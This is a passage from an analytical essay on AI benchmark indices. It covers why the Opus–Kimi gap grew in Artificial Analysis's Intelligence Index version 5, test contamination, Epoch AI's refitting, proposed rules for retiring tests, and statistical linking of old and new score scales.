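| HLE-Diamond | Public | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Private | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode together have 30% of the weight, all of which the company took from tests it removed or cut back. HLE-Diamond's 10% came from Humanity's Last Exam. If Opus and Kimi had scored the same on all those older tests, the new tests would have added at least 9.5 points to the gap, enough to account for the whole increase. The CritPt filter matters little here, because the entire test contributes only 1.6 points.

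Kimi trails furthest on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which both contain difficult academic material. Agentic work in general doesn't seem to be the cause. Kimi has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses the same agent software as Terminal-Bench-Science, and HLE-Diamond doesn't involve tools.

#### Contamination

The old gap between open and closed models may have been too small because the open models had trained on the public tests. *How far behind are open models* looks at 17 benchmarks and measures how many months after a closed model an open model first reached the same score. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. We would expect this difference if the developers of open models trained them more heavily on public material.

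This result has other possible explanations. Evaluators who want to protect private questions often run open models through outside companies, whose setups may make the models perform slightly worse. All three reasoning benchmarks in the study were private, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of secrecy from that of the subject.

For version 5 itself, the evidence for contamination is weak. The private share of the index had already risen from about 20% to 45% in September, and the gap in version 4.3 was still only 3 points. In the table above, the two public tests have the same total weight as the two private ones, but they add about 7 points to the gap, while the private ones add a little over 4. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Terminal-Bench-Science, a public test, was still in its first release and may not have had time to leak.

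The best evidence would be Opus's and Kimi's scores on every test in both versions. If Kimi matched Opus on the public tests that were removed but scored well below it on the private tests that were kept, contamination would be the likely cause. If Kimi matched Opus on both groups, it is probably just weaker at what the new tests measure. Artificial Analysis evidently ran some of the newest models on both versions, since it reports the effort spreads of Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for each.

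#### Measuring the gap in days

Stretching the scale doesn't change how long an open model takes to catch up, because that depends only on which model scored higher. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with the company's Progress Index. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the model was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind at release. The new model was therefore closer to the frontier in time, although the gap in index points had just quadrupled.

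The lag in days grows by one every day until a stronger open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3. The lag also depends on the kind of task. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a much longer lag on cybersecurity tests.

### Epoch AI's continuous refit

Epoch AI refits its whole index as it adds benchmarks and keeps the saturated ones to place older systems on it, so it has less need to retire any. It doesn't number the versions of the index.

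The drawback is that a system's value can change when nobody has retested it. The two fixed reference points alone can cause this. Suppose the fit gives raw values of 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 3.0 for a newer model. Epoch AI fixes the first two at 130 and 150, so the newer model gets 160. If results from a new benchmark then lower GPT-5's raw value to 1.9, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the newer model rises to 161.6, although its own raw value hasn't changed.

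Values published on the same day all come from the same fit, so comparing them is fair. Comparing a value from March with one from November can mislead, because they come from different fits. Globaia warns readers of its chart that earlier scores can shift by a few points between updates. An evaluator who refits continuously should therefore archive every fit with its date, so that people can check the values behind an earlier claim.

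When Epoch AI corrected the faulty problems in FrontierMath, it kept the old version in the index beside the new one. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* says that if a model has taken both versions, only the newer score counts. This prevents the index from counting nearly the same problems twice. It also means that no model in the fit has scores on both versions of a benchmark, so Epoch AI has to estimate their relative difficulty through other tests. Models that took both would have provided the most direct link between the versions, and Epoch AI could publish that comparison separately.

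### Rules for a fair revision

An evaluator can't register today the tests that will be needed in two years, because many of them don't exist yet. But it can register how it will choose them. A workable set of rules might look like this, with the numbers adjusted to the battery:

1. **Dates.** The list changes only on March 1 and September 1, and the evaluator announces each change a month ahead. Corrections of errors can happen at any time, but they apply to every system at once. Artificial Analysis did this in November when it regraded all models on CritPt v2.
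2. **Retirement.** A test leaves when the five best systems, from at least three developers, all score above 90% of the attainable maximum. It also leaves if reviewers find faults in more than a tenth of its items, or if several systems do at least 5 points better on its public items than on matched private ones.
3. **Entry.** A replacement covers the same kind of work and inherits the old test's weight. The evaluator names the candidates before running any leading system on them. If more than one qualifies, a lottery decides.
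4. **Overlap.** For three months, every new system takes both versions, and the evaluator publishes both totals.
5. **Linking.** A list of systems, fixed beforehand, takes both versions. It includes weak and strong systems, open and closed ones, and several developers.
6. **Archive.** Old totals and scores on individual tests stay public, labelled with their version. Where the evaluator can still run an old system, it recomputes the total on the new list.

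The retirement rule isn't entirely neutral, because a test that no longer separates the leaders can still show that other models are behind. If the leaders score 95% and an open model scores 80%, dropping the test removes the evidence of that gap. Artificial Analysis reduces this loss by continuing to run the retired tests IFBench and GDPval-AA outside the index.

Inheriting the weight also makes it harder to shift a battery towards new kinds of work, such as agentic tasks. An evaluator can still change the weights on a scheduled date, but should also publish the results with the old weights, so that readers can see how much of any change in the ranking comes from the new weights.

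An overlap period requires less testing than running two full batteries, because tests that stay in the list need to run only once. Version 5 kept four tests from version 4.3 in the same editions, and together they have 35% of its weight. The overlap can also reveal changes in scores that a simple switch would hide. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it reported that models' scores on that test's own index fell by 2 points on average, but by a median of only 0.6. An average drop so far above the median suggests that a few models fell much further than the rest. If those models had done unusually well on the 600 published questions that the company removed, contamination would be a good explanation.

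### Linking the old scale to the new

People who run school exams have long dealt with a similar problem. As the blogger datamager points out, the SAT, an American university entrance exam, gets new questions every year, but nobody's score falls because that year's booklet was harder. The method relies on something that the old and new versions share, either questions or people. For a battery, it can be a set of systems that take both versions:

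| System | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 35 |
| C | 50 | 50 |

These results lie on a straight line:

$$\text{new} = 1.5 \times \text{old} - 25.$$

Using the line, a retired system that scored 36 on the old version would get about 29 on the new one, without anyone having to run it again. The line also converts a gap of 3 points on the old version to 4.5 on the new one, so a gap that widens from 3 to 4.5 reflects only the change of version. The method that Ho and colleagues developed for Epoch AI also makes scores comparable, using S-shaped curves and dozens of benchmarks.

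The link fails if the relation between the versions is different for different groups of systems. Suppose A, B and C are all closed models, and an open model, D, scored 47 on the old version. The line predicts a score of 45.5 on the new version, but D scores 34. If other open models fall short by similar amounts, the line would overstate their converted scores by more than 11 points. A chart that joined converted old scores to actual new ones would then show a false drop for open models on the day of the switch. Adding D to the calculation wouldn't solve this, because the new line would fall between the two groups and fit neither.

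A link can also fail because the shared systems are too similar. Suppose only two systems take both versions, scoring 48 and 52 on the old one and 47 and 53 on the new one, which again gives a slope of 1.5. A random error of one point in each new score could have made them 46 and 54, or 48 and 52, and the slope would then be 2 or 1. For a system that scored 20 on the old version, a slope of 1.5 predicts a new score of 5, while slopes of 2 and 1 predict −10 and 20. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index may have this problem, since Globaia found that Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models.

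The published results suggest that no single line relates version 4.3 scores to version 5 scores. A slope of 1.45 fits the spread of Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores, a slope of 2 fits GPT-6.1 Sol's, and the gap between Astra and GLM-5.3 more than doubled. An exam board can link two SAT booklets because it writes both to test the same material. Artificial Analysis deliberately changed what its index tests, so even a perfect link could only show how scores on one mixture of tasks tend to relate to scores on another.

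An evaluator can check a link by leaving out some of the shared systems, predicting their new scores from their old ones, and measuring the errors. If the predictions are typically off by 5 points, the link is good enough to show that a system scoring 60 has improved on one scoring 30, but not to show that a 3-point lead is real. When the errors are too large, it is better to publish two separate series. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* similarly divides the history of open models into eras and compares open and closed models on the benchmarks that mattered in each, starting with four for 2022 to 2024.
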